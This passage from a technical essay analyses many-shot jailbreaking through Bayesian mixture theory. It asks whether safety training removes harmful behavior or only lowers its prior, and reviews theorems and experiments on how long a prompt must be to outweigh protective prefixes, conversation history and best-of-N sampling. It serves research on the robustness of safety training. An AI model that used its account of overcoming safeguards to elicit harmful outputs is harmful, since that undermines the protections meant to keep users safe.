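Suppose the first shot in the worked example still adds 0.405 to the log odds, but d is 0.5. The hundredth shot then adds only 0.02. For a prior of 1 in 1,000, the crossover moves from 17 shots to 17 squared, or about 290. At 128 shots, the most that *Belief Dynamics* used, the hypothesis would have a probability of 9%. Lowering the prior to 1 in 1,000,000 now quadruples the crossover count, instead of doubling it as in the simplest theory.

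| Discount exponent d | Crossover, prior 1 in 1,000 | Crossover, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 34 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 110 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 290 | 1,160 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 84,000 | 1.3 million | 16 |

An experimenter who assumes that every shot is worth as much as the first could mistake a mildly improbable behavior for an almost impossible one. Suppose a crossover comes at 100 shots and the first shot adds 0.405. Without a discount, the prior odds against the hypothesis would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. If d were 0.25, they would be 370,000 to 1, and if it were 0.5, 58 to 1. These values of d are only illustrations.

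Using the steepness of the curve at its midpoint causes the opposite error. By then, each shot adds less than the earlier ones did, so extending a straight line back to zero shots leaves out some of the evidence. The corrected rule is

ln((1−ρ)/ρ) = midpoint × steepness / (1−d)

For the crossover at 290 shots, the old rule gives prior odds of about 32 to 1 against, when the correct odds are 999 to 1 against. Dividing the log odds by 1−d corrects the error, but the experimenter has to know d.

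The surprise budget doesn't apply here, because a model that discounts evidence this way isn't a Bayesian mixture. In the example with d at 0.5, the model keeps predicting the rival's answers for hundreds of shots, and its total excess loss is about 119 units instead of 6.9. The budget formula would convert that loss into an upper limit on the prior of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰, but the actual prior is 1 in 1,000.

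Steering can help estimate the discount. If each step in steering strength adds 2 units to the log odds, the crossover in this example moves from 290 shots to 147 and then to 51. The square roots of these counts are about 17.0, 12.1 and 7.2, which are evenly spaced. With no discount, the counts themselves would be evenly spaced. An experimenter could look for the value of d that makes the rescaled crossovers evenly spaced, as long as the effect of steering stays additive. The fits in *Belief Dynamics* use this kind of information, since they cover many steering strengths at once.

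A discount also affects comparisons between models. Suppose one model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the hypothesis and a second model needs twice as many examples. With equal evidence per shot and no discount, the second model's prior odds would be 1,000,000 to 1. With the same γ and a d of 0.5 in both models, doubling the count multiplies the log odds by 1.41, so the second model's prior odds would be about 17,500 to 1. If the discounts differ, ranking the models' priors by the number of examples needed may give the wrong order. A model with a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 and a d of 0.25 crosses over after 110 shots, while one with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a d of 0.5 needs 290.

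## Does safety training lower the prior or remove the behavior?

Developers use post-training partly to stop behaviors such as insulting users or giving dangerous instructions. Such training might lower only ρ, the model's prior on the kind of speaker who would behave that way. The model could then still predict how that speaker answers, and enough examples could bring the behavior back. But if training changes those predictions, more examples may never fully restore the behavior.

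### What each change would do to the curve

In the worked example, the hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and gives the demonstrated answer 90% of the time, compared with 60% for its rival. The table shows how three effects of training would change the curve.

| Effect of training | Crossover | Shots for the hypothesis to go from 10% to 90% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 11 | 90% |
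| Prior falls to 1 in 1,000,000 | 34 | 11 | 90% |
| Each shot provides half as much evidence | 34 | 22 | 90% |
| Hypothesis gives the answer only 70% of the time | 45 | 29 | 70% |

Cutting the prior a thousandfold or halving the evidence per shot moves the crossover to 34 shots in either case. The lower prior only shifts the curve to the right, while the weaker evidence also makes it less steep. A loss of knowledge should lower the curve's ceiling, flatten the curve, or both.

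There is a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to act somewhat like a lower prior. Developers often reward good replies while penalizing the model for moving too far, in KL divergence, from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to this problem. If two replies to a prompt differ in reward by g, the ideal trained model has

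trained odds of the worse reply = original odds × e^(−βg)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model. Training thus subtracts a constant, βg, from the log odds, as a lower prior would.

But the formula applies to replies, not to speakers. Suppose training divides the odds of the demonstrated answer by 1,000 on every prompt. In the worked example, a model certain of the hypothesis gives that answer at odds of 9 to 1. Training would lower those odds to 9 to 1,000, so the ceiling on the answer's probability would fall from 90% to 0.9%, and no number of shots could raise it. If the speaker always gave the answer, the answer's odds would keep growing with every shot, and the same training would only delay the behavior. The formula also describes the exact optimum on the training prompts. If few of those are long lists of harmful examples, the formula doesn't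 determine how the model will respond to such a list.

### Fine-tuning on one of five sources

Arora and colleagues tested both possibilities on small networks trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset with five equally probable hypotheses. They fine-tuned each network on documents from just one hypothesis, varying the amount of text from 1% to 100% of what the network would see in five passes through the pretraining data. They then fitted their Bayesian law to the in-context learning curves for all five hypotheses.

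Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the fitted priors but not the probability that each hypothesis assigned to its own examples. After a certain amount of training, the prior suddenly concentrated on the favored hypothesis, and larger networks took more training to reach that point.

With enough data, fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities that the other four hypotheses gave to their own examples, which is the lower ceiling we would expect from a loss of knowledge. This drop began after about the same amount of fine-tuning in networks of every size, even though the prior took longer to change in larger networks. In a separate comparison, where every network had made the same number of passes through the pretraining data, the smaller ones seemed to lose knowledge faster. Arora and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small networks being undertrained.

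The fits are least reliable where fine-tuning removes the most knowledge. In the 16-layer network, the Bayesian law's error rose from 0.029 with the least fine-tuning to 0.113 with the most, and the other three laws fit about as badly. The evidence that light fine-tuning mostly changes the prior is therefore stronger than any estimate of how much knowledge heavy fine-tuning removes.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred text came from the favored hypothesis and the rejected text from one of the other four. This lowered the probabilities that all five hypotheses, including the favored one, gave to their own examples.

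That can happen because the method rewards only the relative difference. Suppose the preferred text's probability falls from 10% to 5% while the rejected text's falls from 10% to 0.1%. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 50, which counts as an improvement even though the model is now half as likely to produce the preferred text.

Arora and colleagues conclude that preference optimization affects more of a network's knowledge than supervised fine-tuning does. Preference optimization also made every law fit worse. The average errors for the undertrained networks were in the tens of thousands or more, so the priors fitted to those networks are meaningless.

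### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted priors for harmful requests and for the three undesirable personas were lower in the tuned model. But with enough examples, the posterior still approached its maximum. They take this as further evidence that real instruction tuning changes only the prior, perhaps because developers spend so little computation on it compared with pretraining. (If so, the conclusion may not hold for models that receive much more reinforcement learning.)

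Their appendix complicates this conclusion, because the other fitted numbers changed too. Each ceiling below is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to its own examples. The persona sets have two ceilings, one for answers with the trait and one for answers without it. K is the efficiency coefficient from the Bayesian law.

| Question set | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned | K, base | K, tuned |
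|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.62 and 0.61 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.62 and 0.53 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

On the persona questions, the ceilings rose, whereas a loss of knowledge would have lowered them. With enough examples, the tuned model played either role almost perfectly, while the base model gave the matching answer only a little more often than chance. K fell by a factor of two to four, but the evidence per shot may not have fallen, because the two personas' answers may have become easier to tell apart.

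On harmful requests, the ceiling fell by more than half, which would happen if training had removed part of the behavior. But it would also happen if the tuned model had only learned to begin its replies differently, because the researchers measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase, not of a whole harmful reply. The fit was much worse on this set, with an error of 0.19 for the tuned model, compared with about 0.02 on the persona questions.

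The lower prior is only part of what changed, even in this one pair of models. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow a chat format and give useful answers, so comparing the finished models can't isolate the effect of safety training.

### A higher intercept with the same exponent

Anil and colleagues fitted their power law, C × n^(−α) + F, at several points during post-training. On logarithmic axes, the intercept depends on C and the slope on the exponent α. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly changed the intercept and didn't reduce the exponent. They write in one place that the intercept falls and in another that it rises. In terms of negative log-likelihood it rises, because the unwanted reply becomes less probable.

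The effect on shot counts depends on the exponent. If F is zero, the number of shots needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

With an exponent of 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of shots needed to reach a given probability. For example, the answer reaches a probability of 61% after 16 shots if C is 2, and after 64 shots if C is 4. With an exponent of 0.25, doubling C would multiply the number of shots by 16. Training that raises only the intercept can therefore greatly increase the number of shots needed to elicit a behavior, but a long enough prompt can still elicit it.

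Anil and colleagues then targeted the problem directly by training models to respond well to prompts containing up to ten examples of unwanted behavior. The intercept rose again with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the exponent stayed about the same. F, the curve's eventual level, didn't change significantly either. They don't rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning could work better, but say it would have to lower the exponent or raise F.

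A higher intercept multiplies the number of shots needed, while a lower prior in the simplest Bayesian model adds the same number at every point on the curve, so the two aren't quite the same. For example, doubling C with an exponent of 0.5 would turn 4 shots into 16 and 100 into 400.

A lower prior can also flatten the slope over a short range. *Belief Dynamics* assumes that the probability of the answer equals the probability of the hypothesis. Under that assumption, with the evidence per shot held at 0.405, a power law fitted to the values at 1 and 10 shots would have an exponent of 0.35 for a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 0.14 for 1 in 1,000,000. A smaller exponent therefore doesn't prove that the model has become worse at learning from examples.

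Training can also raise the intercept by making a model more confident in all its answers. If this doubled the log odds on every yes/no question, the negative log-likelihood of an improbable answer would roughly double at every number of shots, so C would double and α would stay the same. In the worked example, an experimenter would then infer a prior of about 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but the crossover would stay at 17 shots because doubling log odds of zero leaves them at zero. Anil and colleagues considered this possibility for reinforcement learning and report experiments that rule it out as the main cause of the higher intercept.

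### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that fine-tuning can change the slope. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained many examples of an assistant giving harmful or insulting answers, followed by an appropriate final reply, which was the only part the model learned from. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

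They tested the model on four sets of unwanted behavior, two of them from sources not used in training. On the insults, the slope of the negative log-likelihood on logarithmic axes went from −0.013 before training to +0.001 after, so additional examples no longer made an insult more likely. On the two new sources, the slopes after training were +0.010 and +0.002. The slope was still negative only on the remaining set, at −0.011, though it was flatter than before.

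The model's replies also improved. When the prompt contained 48 examples of insults, two other language models judged only 3% to 4% of the original model's replies appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model could still learn a new task from examples alone, labeling strings of digits as odd or even with essentially the same accuracy as before. However, the judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary long conversations.

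Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning worked, when Anil and colleagues' had not, because their training prompts had more varied formats. Without that variety, they say, the model doesn't generalize beyond its training set. The two experiments also used different models and numbers of examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was limited to 8,192 tokens in Ackerman and Panickssery's setup, which limited most tests to 48 examples. The slope might turn downward again in longer prompts, although Anil and colleagues did not see this in larger models with hundreds of examples. For the set whose slope was still negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that failures would begin at around 256 examples, about four times as many as fit in the model's context.

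A lower prior could account for some flattening over such a short range, but it can't account for a slope that becomes positive, because each example would still favor the unwanted behavior. A likelier Bayesian explanation is that the training introduced a rival hypothesis, that the assistant behaves badly for a while and then recovers. This hypothesis and the hypothesis that the assistant keeps behaving badly predict the same bad examples and differ only in the final reply, so the examples provide no evidence for one over the other. If so, the evidence per shot can fall to zero without the training having removed anything the model had learned about insults. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't fit a Bayesian formula, so this explanation is untested.

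### Harder to steer after post-training

Other recent studies find that post-training can weaken a model's response to its prompt even when the behavior is harmless. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compares base and instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It distinguishes between using examples to bring out an ability the model already has and using them to override the model's expectations, for example so that it imitates one person's survey answers. Adopting an unusual persona is closer to the second use.

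For tasks that required overriding expectations, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override easily. They also mention two other possible causes, too much training on questions with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

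Their results average over different numbers of examples, in prompts of at most 1,024 tokens, so they can't distinguish a stronger prior from weaker evidence per example. Tuned models that only needed more examples would score worse on this test even if they eventually caught up.

The tuned models' confidence also raised their loss. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss (average negative log-likelihood) from 1.50 to 4.10. When the tuned model was wrong, it gave the correct answer a far lower probability than the untuned model did. A prior estimated from the loss could therefore look much more extreme than the model's choices suggest.

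Sorensen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base models on many sets of examples, each drawn from a single person or source. On new multiple-choice tasks, the fine-tuned models matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. So whether fine-tuning makes a model worse at using examples depends on what the training rewards.

Dierking and colleagues looked more directly at whether trained models lose knowledge. They trained models to prefer one side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual choice and one that favors the group. They then tested which side the models chose by default, whether the models could take the other side when instructed, and whether the models could recognize which answer that side would give. The study used instructions instead of examples, so its results don't provide shot counts.

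With supervised fine-tuning, the models' default answers moved almost entirely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. As training continued, the models became steadily worse at taking the opposing side when told to. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning had similar effects. In most of the failures, the models also couldn't tell which answer the opposing side called for. A smaller share looked like refusals to give an answer the models recognized. Lowering the prior of the opposing side shouldn't make its answer harder to recognize, because the prompt describes that side and asks only which answer fits it.

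Yet the knowledge came back quickly when Dierking and colleagues briefly trained Llama-3.1 models on recognition questions for both sides. The models' recognition and ability to follow opposing instructions had both fallen to nearly zero. After the brief training, both measures rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept the default answers from their earlier training. The researchers caution that part of the recovery may come from similar wording in the two kinds of prompts. Still, the fast recovery on new questions suggests that the one-sided training had made the knowledge hard to use without erasing it. A flat curve or a low ceiling may likewise mean only that prompting can't elicit a behavior the model still has.

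## Can a long enough prompt bring out any behavior a model might show?

Training can make a behavior rare without making it impossible. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring the behavior out, however rare it has become. The proof supports a narrower claim than their summaries of it. They write in their conference slides that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt", and they make a similar claim in the paper's abstract about any behavior with a finite probability. Read literally, the claim in the abstract would cover almost everything, because standard language models give every sentence some chance of following every prompt. They compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero.

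### Scores and components

The framework, called behavior expectation bounds, starts with a scoring function for one kind of behavior, such as politeness. It gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The expected behavior of a model after a prompt s is the average score of its next sentence:

B(s) = Σ P(x | s) × score(x), summed over the possible next sentences x

A model that insults the user 5% of the time (scored −1) and is polite the rest of the time (scored +1) has an expected score of 0.90.

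The next step is to write the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P(text) = ρ × P₋(text) + (1−ρ) × P₊(text)

The equation applies to whole texts, not to each sentence. The model must act as if it picked one component at the start and kept it to the end, like someone who draws one coin from the bag and tosses only that one. Wolf and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training text comes from many sources, some nastier than others, which can be sorted into two groups.

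The ill-behaved component has to meet two conditions:

- It stays bad. Its expected score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.
- It stays distinguishable. After any number of sentences sampled from P₋, the next one still provides more than β units of evidence, on average, for P₋ over P₊.

β is therefore a lower limit on the evidence per sentence, measured as a KL divergence. The version that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024 applies the second condition to the very first sentence too, which the proof needs.

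### The theorem

A model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε greater than zero, some prompt brings its expected score below γ + ε. Theorem 1 states that a model is γ-prompt-misalignable for a behavior whenever it has such a decomposition with ρ greater than zero, and that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × [ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

To prove this, we sample k sentences from the ill-behaved component. Each adds more than β to the expected log-likelihood ratio, so the expected total is more than kβ. An average can't exceed all the values being averaged, so at least one sequence of k sentences must have a log-likelihood ratio above kβ, and we can use that sequence as the prompt.

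By Bayes' rule, the weight of the well-behaved component after this prompt is at most

[(1−ρ)/ρ] × e^(−kβ)

Any two scores differ by at most 2, so the model's expected score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most twice this weight. With k set to the length in the theorem, the difference is less than ε. The ill-behaved component's expected score is at most γ after every prompt, so the model's expected score is below γ + ε.

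The prompt length is the crossover formula with β in place of Δ, plus a margin. For a small prior ρ, reaching even odds takes ln(1/ρ)/β sentences. The remaining ln(4/ε)/β sentences bring the model to near certainty.

In the worked example with a prior of 1 in 1,000, if the demonstrated answer scores −1 and the other answer +1, the hypothesis has an expected score of −0.8 and its rival −0.2. Answers sampled from the hypothetical speaker provide 0.23 units of evidence each, so the theorem guarantees a score below −0.7 with a prompt of about 47 shots. A prompt containing only demonstrated answers would reach that score in 22 shots. The theorem gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt that works, and the true minimum may be much lower.

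An existence proof might concern one freakish prompt among trillions. Wolf and colleagues address this with a further theorem about sampled prompts, which also limits how much the evidence can vary. It requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio over n sentences to be less than nσ². A prompt sampled from P₋ then works with probability 1−δ if its length exceeds both

(2/β) × [ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] and 4σ²/(β²δ)

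Doubling the prompt's length therefore compensates for most unlucky samples, provided the prompt is also long enough for the variation to average out.

### Protective prefixes, conversations and repeated sampling

Developers often place instructions at the start of every prompt to encourage good behavior. In this framework, a protective prefix is evidence for the well-behaved component, and an attacker has to outweigh it. Suppose the prefix is s₀ sentences long, sampled from P₊, and each of its sentences provides at most β′ units of evidence on average. The attacker then needs at most this many extra sentences, with a probability of failure of δ:

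(β′/β) × s₀ + (σ/β) × √(s₀/δ) + 1

The result needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. The ill-behaved component must remain distinguishable after any prefix that ends in a bad sentence, and it must give every bad sentence a higher probability than the well-behaved component does.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect as a prefix. If a user bluntly asks for something offensive and the model refuses, the refusal stays in the prompt and makes another refusal more likely. The user has to offset each reply with more text, so bringing out the behavior takes more bad text in total in a conversation than in a single long prompt.

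A developer might also generate N replies and show only the best-scoring one. The user then sees a bad reply only if all N are bad. That requires nearly all of the model's weight to be on the ill-behaved component, but the weight shifts there quickly as evidence accumulates, so the prompt needs to be only (ln N)/β longer.

The table applies these formulas to the values Wolf and colleagues estimated for a Llama model (β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50), with a 10% probability of failure where the theorem allows one.

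| Protection | Extra sentences that suffice |
|---|---|
| Prefix of 10 sentences | 20 |
| Five replies of two sentences each | 38 |
| Best of 1,000 replies | 0.35 |

All three protections increase the length of the prompt needed to bring out a behavior, but only by a finite amount. Wolf and colleagues suggest that controlling a model's activations might work better, since their theorems cover only models with unaltered weights and activations. But if steering the activations only adds a constant to the log odds, as in the formula from *Belief Dynamics*, it would also just increase the prompt length needed.

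### Experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to stand in for the ill-behaved component. They trained a small set of added weights on statements from the persona evaluations, and did this for two traits, a lack of agreeableness and opposition to immigration.

To estimate β, the researchers sampled prompts of various lengths from the ill-behaved copy. They then compared the probabilities it gave to the next eight tokens with those from the original chat model, which stood in for the well-behaved component. For agreeableness, the KL divergence stayed above about 20 as the prompts grew, and the estimate for immigration was about half that. A neutral passage at the start lowered the divergence, but a single bad sentence after it raised it back to around 20.

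A second experiment tested whether the chat model would come to resemble the ill-behaved copy. If the chat model is a mixture that contains P₋, the theory gives

KL(P₋‖model) < ln(1 + e^(ln(1/ρ) − βk)) after k sentences

When ρ is small, the right side starts near ln(1/ρ), falls by β with each sentence and flattens near zero. The measured divergence also fell toward zero. A straight line fitted to its values over the first three sentences put the crossover, ln(1/ρ)/β, at about 3 sentences.

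To check the model's actual replies, the researchers then generated 10 prompts of at least 10 sentences, sampled 32 replies after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. After one sentence, every reply was good. As the prompts got longer, the replies became a mix of bad ones and attempts to avoid the behavior. This change came at roughly the predicted length, and a default protective prefix delayed the change by about one sentence. The pretrained version of the model, which had no such training, already gave bad replies after one sentence.

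The agreement supports the general picture, but it is a modest test. Both the prediction and the outcome came from prompts written by the same fine-tuned copy, and the prediction is based on a line through a few points. The result shows that two measures of the same change agree, but it doesn't independently confirm the prior.

Prompt formatting matters more than the main result suggests. In the experiment that measured β, the researchers separated the bad sentences with line breaks, and the chat model stayed well-behaved. They chose this format because they needed a model that would resist the prompt. In the second experiment, they separated the sentences with the markers that Llama uses for conversation turns, and the same chat model behaved badly.

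If the chat model were a mixture containing the line-break version of P₋, the surprise budget would cap its total excess loss on that component's text at ln(1/ρ) on average. An excess of 20 units per sentence over five sentences would put ρ, the component's weight, below 1 in 10⁴³. So the chat model gave that component almost no weight, if it contained it at all, while a component that wrote similar sentences in another format was easy to bring out. Any estimate of ρ from such an experiment therefore applies only to the behavior in the format tested.

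### Rare behaviors that no prompt makes more common

A behavior can have a nonzero probability without any prompt making it more likely. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence one time in a million, regardless of the preceding text. Even after a prompt with ten thousand bad sentences, the probability of another is still one in a million. If good sentences score 1 and bad ones score −1, the model's expected score is 0.999998 after every prompt.

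This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model has no suitable ill-behaved component. For one-sentence texts, we could write the model as a mixture in which an always-bad component has a weight of one in a million. But the model produces two bad sentences in a row only one time in 10¹², so for two-sentence texts that component's weight can't exceed 1 in 10¹². For three sentences the limit is 1 in 10¹⁸, and no positive weight works for every length. A component that was bad only 60% of the time would have the same problem. As the text got longer, the constant-rate model would give the component's typical output a smaller and smaller fraction of the probability the component itself gives it, and that fraction would eventually fall below any fixed positive weight.

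The next table compares this model with three others that have the same one-in-a-million chance of opening with a bad sentence.

| Model | Chance of another bad sentence after ten in a row |
|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Always follows a bad sentence with an apology | 0% |
| Imitates a speaker who reforms with probability one half after each bad sentence | 50% |
| Picks a good or bad speaker at the start and keeps to it | 100% |

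Only the last model satisfies the theorem's assumptions. In the third, a prompt can greatly raise the chance of a bad sentence, but the speaker's tendency to reform limits that chance no matter how many examples the prompt contains. With scores of −1 and +1, the expected score never falls below zero, and the theorem requires a negative expected score. Knowing only how often each model misbehaves unprompted wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

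Real models lie somewhere between these extremes, and training may shift where they lie. After Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned a Llama model, extra examples of insults no longer made an insult more likely, so over the prompt lengths they tested, it behaved more like the first model than the last. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a prompt to exist, so such a model could still misbehave in response to a different kind of prompt.

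The result still holds if distinguishability weakens somewhat as the prompt grows. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the evidence from the nth sentence shrink in proportion to n^(−η), where 0 ≤ η < 1. The total evidence still grows without limit, in proportion to n^(1−η), so a long enough prompt still brings out the behavior. *Belief Dynamics* builds the same growth into its formula, where the discount exponent d corresponds to η.

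If the evidence from each sentence declines faster, the guarantee becomes useless or disappears. If the nth sentence provided 1/n units of evidence, the total would still grow without limit, but a rare behavior would need an impractically long prompt. If it provided 1/n², the total would never exceed about 1.64 units, and sampled sentences could not, on average, overcome prior odds worse than about 5 to 1. An ill-behaved speaker whose later sentences read much like anyone else's would fit this description.

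### Does the model have to be a mixture?

Wolf and colleagues answer the objection that real models are not mixtures by noting that any model of its training text can be written as a sum over the sources of that text. They add that the weights of the components change with the prompt, so the model isn't a fixed blend of good and bad sentences. Both points are fair, but the theorem requires a decomposition whose bad part remains bad and distinguishable at every prompt length, and the existence of different sources doesn't guarantee one. After reinforcement learning, the model is also no longer simply a model of those sources.

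For their other evidence, they gave the 7B and 13B Llama models statements that expressed desired or undesired behavior and recorded the activations at the last token. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell the two kinds of statement apart, with an average accuracy of about 95% across 100 behaviors. They argue from this separation that a distinct ill-behaved component makes a real contribution to the model's output.

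The classifier result shows that the models represent the difference between good and bad statements. A model needs such a representation both to imitate bad speakers and to refuse them. The constant-rate model could recognize every bad prompt perfectly and still ignore it. The theorem depends on how the output changes over a long text, and activations measured at the end of a statement can't establish that. The paper leaves a more realistic account of how personas combine to future work.

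The theorem also scores only the next sentence, so if a model begins to comply with a harmful request and then stops, the opening sentence still counts as a success for the attacker. Wolf and colleagues respond that the unit could be a paragraph instead of a sentence, with different values of ρ and β. The choice of unit hardly matters in their mixture, because a model that has settled on the ill-behaved component continues in the same way. But if a model can change speakers partway through a reply, one bad sentence is much weaker evidence about the rest of it.

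### Finding the prompt and fitting it in

The proof builds its prompt by sampling from the ill-behaved component, which an attacker doesn't have. Wolf and colleagues answer that a substitute is good enough, since prompts from their fine-tuned copy worked on the chat model within a few sentences. This addresses the problem for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. An attacker who can reach a model only through a company's website would have to make the substitute from a different model and hope it was similar enough.

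The finite context window is another practical limit. The definitions allow text of any length, although Wolf and colleagues note in a footnote that they could be restricted to strings that fit in the context window. The guarantee then applies only if the required prompt fits. With a prior of 1 in 1,000,000, a β of 0.01 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about 1,750 sentences, which would exceed a context window of 8,192 tokens unless the sentences averaged fewer than five tokens each.

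Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard, but its effectiveness depends heavily on β. Making the prior a million times smaller adds 1,380 sentences to the prompt needed if β is 0.01, and less than one sentence if β is 20.

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied how hard it is to find good prompts. They tried every possible prompt up to a maximum length on predictors of binary sequences, which were either exact Bayesian predictors or small trained networks. In one case, the training sequences came from two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 70%, and they looked for the prompt that would best make the predictor expect the 70% coin.

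A typical sample from that coin has 70% heads, but the best prompt for the ideal predictor was all heads. Each head adds 1.25 to the log odds of the 70% coin and each tail subtracts 0.98, so a representative sample of the behavior brings it out more slowly than a one-sided sample, as in the worked example. Wenliang and colleagues found the same in a simple decision task, where expert demonstrations were less effective than the best available prompts.

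Many prompts in the search performed almost as well as the best one, so when the researchers estimated performance from a limited sample of task data, the top-scoring prompt often changed from sample to sample. Using more data didn't always help. A near-optimal prompt may be enough for an attacker, but an experimenter who wants the minimum number of shots can't assume that a search has found it.

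For transformers in general, the search can be intractable. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed transformer, a set of questions with desired answers, and a limit on prompt length that is polynomial in the length of the answers. They prove that deciding whether any prompt within the limit brings the loss below a given level is NP-complete, even for a single question. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

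This is a worst-case result about transformers constructed to make finding a prompt difficult. It doesn't show that harmful prompts are hard to find for ordinary chat models, and plain sampling found some in the Llama experiments. It does show that a proof that a prompt exists doesn't always give a practical way to find it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no such prompt exists.

### Limits on what prompts can do

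Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns one persistent trait. If "any behavior" also includes arbitrary patterns of answers, short prompts can't produce them all. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to answer 1,000 yes/no questions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. If the model always gives its most probable answer, each prompt produces one set of answers, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

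Yu and colleagues prove a more general limit. For certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can reach a given loss on every possible set of answers, even if the prompt can grow polynomially with the length of the answers. They also show that when a prompt is far longer than the task, the transformer will, with high probability, give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to all questions that have the same length and last token. Prompts much shorter than the task rarely help a transformer that fails at a long task without a prompt. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems. The mixture theory doesn't explain why very long prompts can fail, because extra evidence never does harm in that theory.

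A Bayesian predictor has limits even with unlimited text. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) examine when a prompt can make such a predictor nearly optimal for a new purpose. A prompt can do this if the target is a single task to which pretraining gave some weight, because a long enough prompt concentrates the posterior on that task. This result is similar to Theorem 1, with a task in place of an ill-behaved component.

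A prompt may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose a predictor has learned from coins of every possible bias, and we want it to expect a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chances. A prompt with mostly tails favors the first coin and one with mostly heads favors the second. A balanced prompt favors neither, since it is evidence for a fair coin. No sequence of tosses leaves the predictor divided between the two extremes. (A language model might get around this if its training text included requests to choose a persona at random, because the random choice would then be a task in its own right.)

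Prompts also fail for tasks that are entirely new to the model, meaning that pretraining gave them no weight and taught nothing that would produce the right behavior. The prior on these tasks is zero, and no evidence can raise it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say which tasks are new in this sense for a large model, since nobody can list the tasks in its training text.

They tested these limits on small transformers and LSTMs trained on sequences of 100 coin tosses. To make a network expect a coin with 20% heads, they compared ordinary prompts with soft prompts, which replace the tokens with adjustable lists of numbers. Of the prompting methods they tried, only soft prompts fed in as internal token representations gave optimal predictions. Six of these vectors outperformed the best ordinary prompt of six tosses, partly because six real tosses carry little information.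 After one head and five tails, an ideal predictor that began with all biases equally likely still expects heads 25% of the time. Even soft prompts couldn't make the networks expect the mixture of two coins, but changing the weights could.

Soft prompts can therefore produce some behavior that text can't. This difference matters when considering whether a network can produce every possible output, which *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines. A function is surjective if every output has at least one input that leads to it. A chain of surjective functions is also surjective, so the paper can examine a network one building block at a time. Whether a block is surjective depends on its weights. For example, an attention layer whose value weights are all zero outputs only zeros for any input. Even if a block is surjective, the input that produces a given output may be a list of numbers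 that doesn't correspond to any text a user could type.

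## Do language models actually update as Bayes' rule requires?

A good fit to a Bayesian formula is weak evidence that a model updates by Bayes' rule, because formulas without a prior fit the measured curves about as well. But exact updating has consequences that hold for every prior, and researchers can test those directly. These tests apply when the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same examples is equally probable, as with tosses of a single coin.

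### What exact updating implies for a coin

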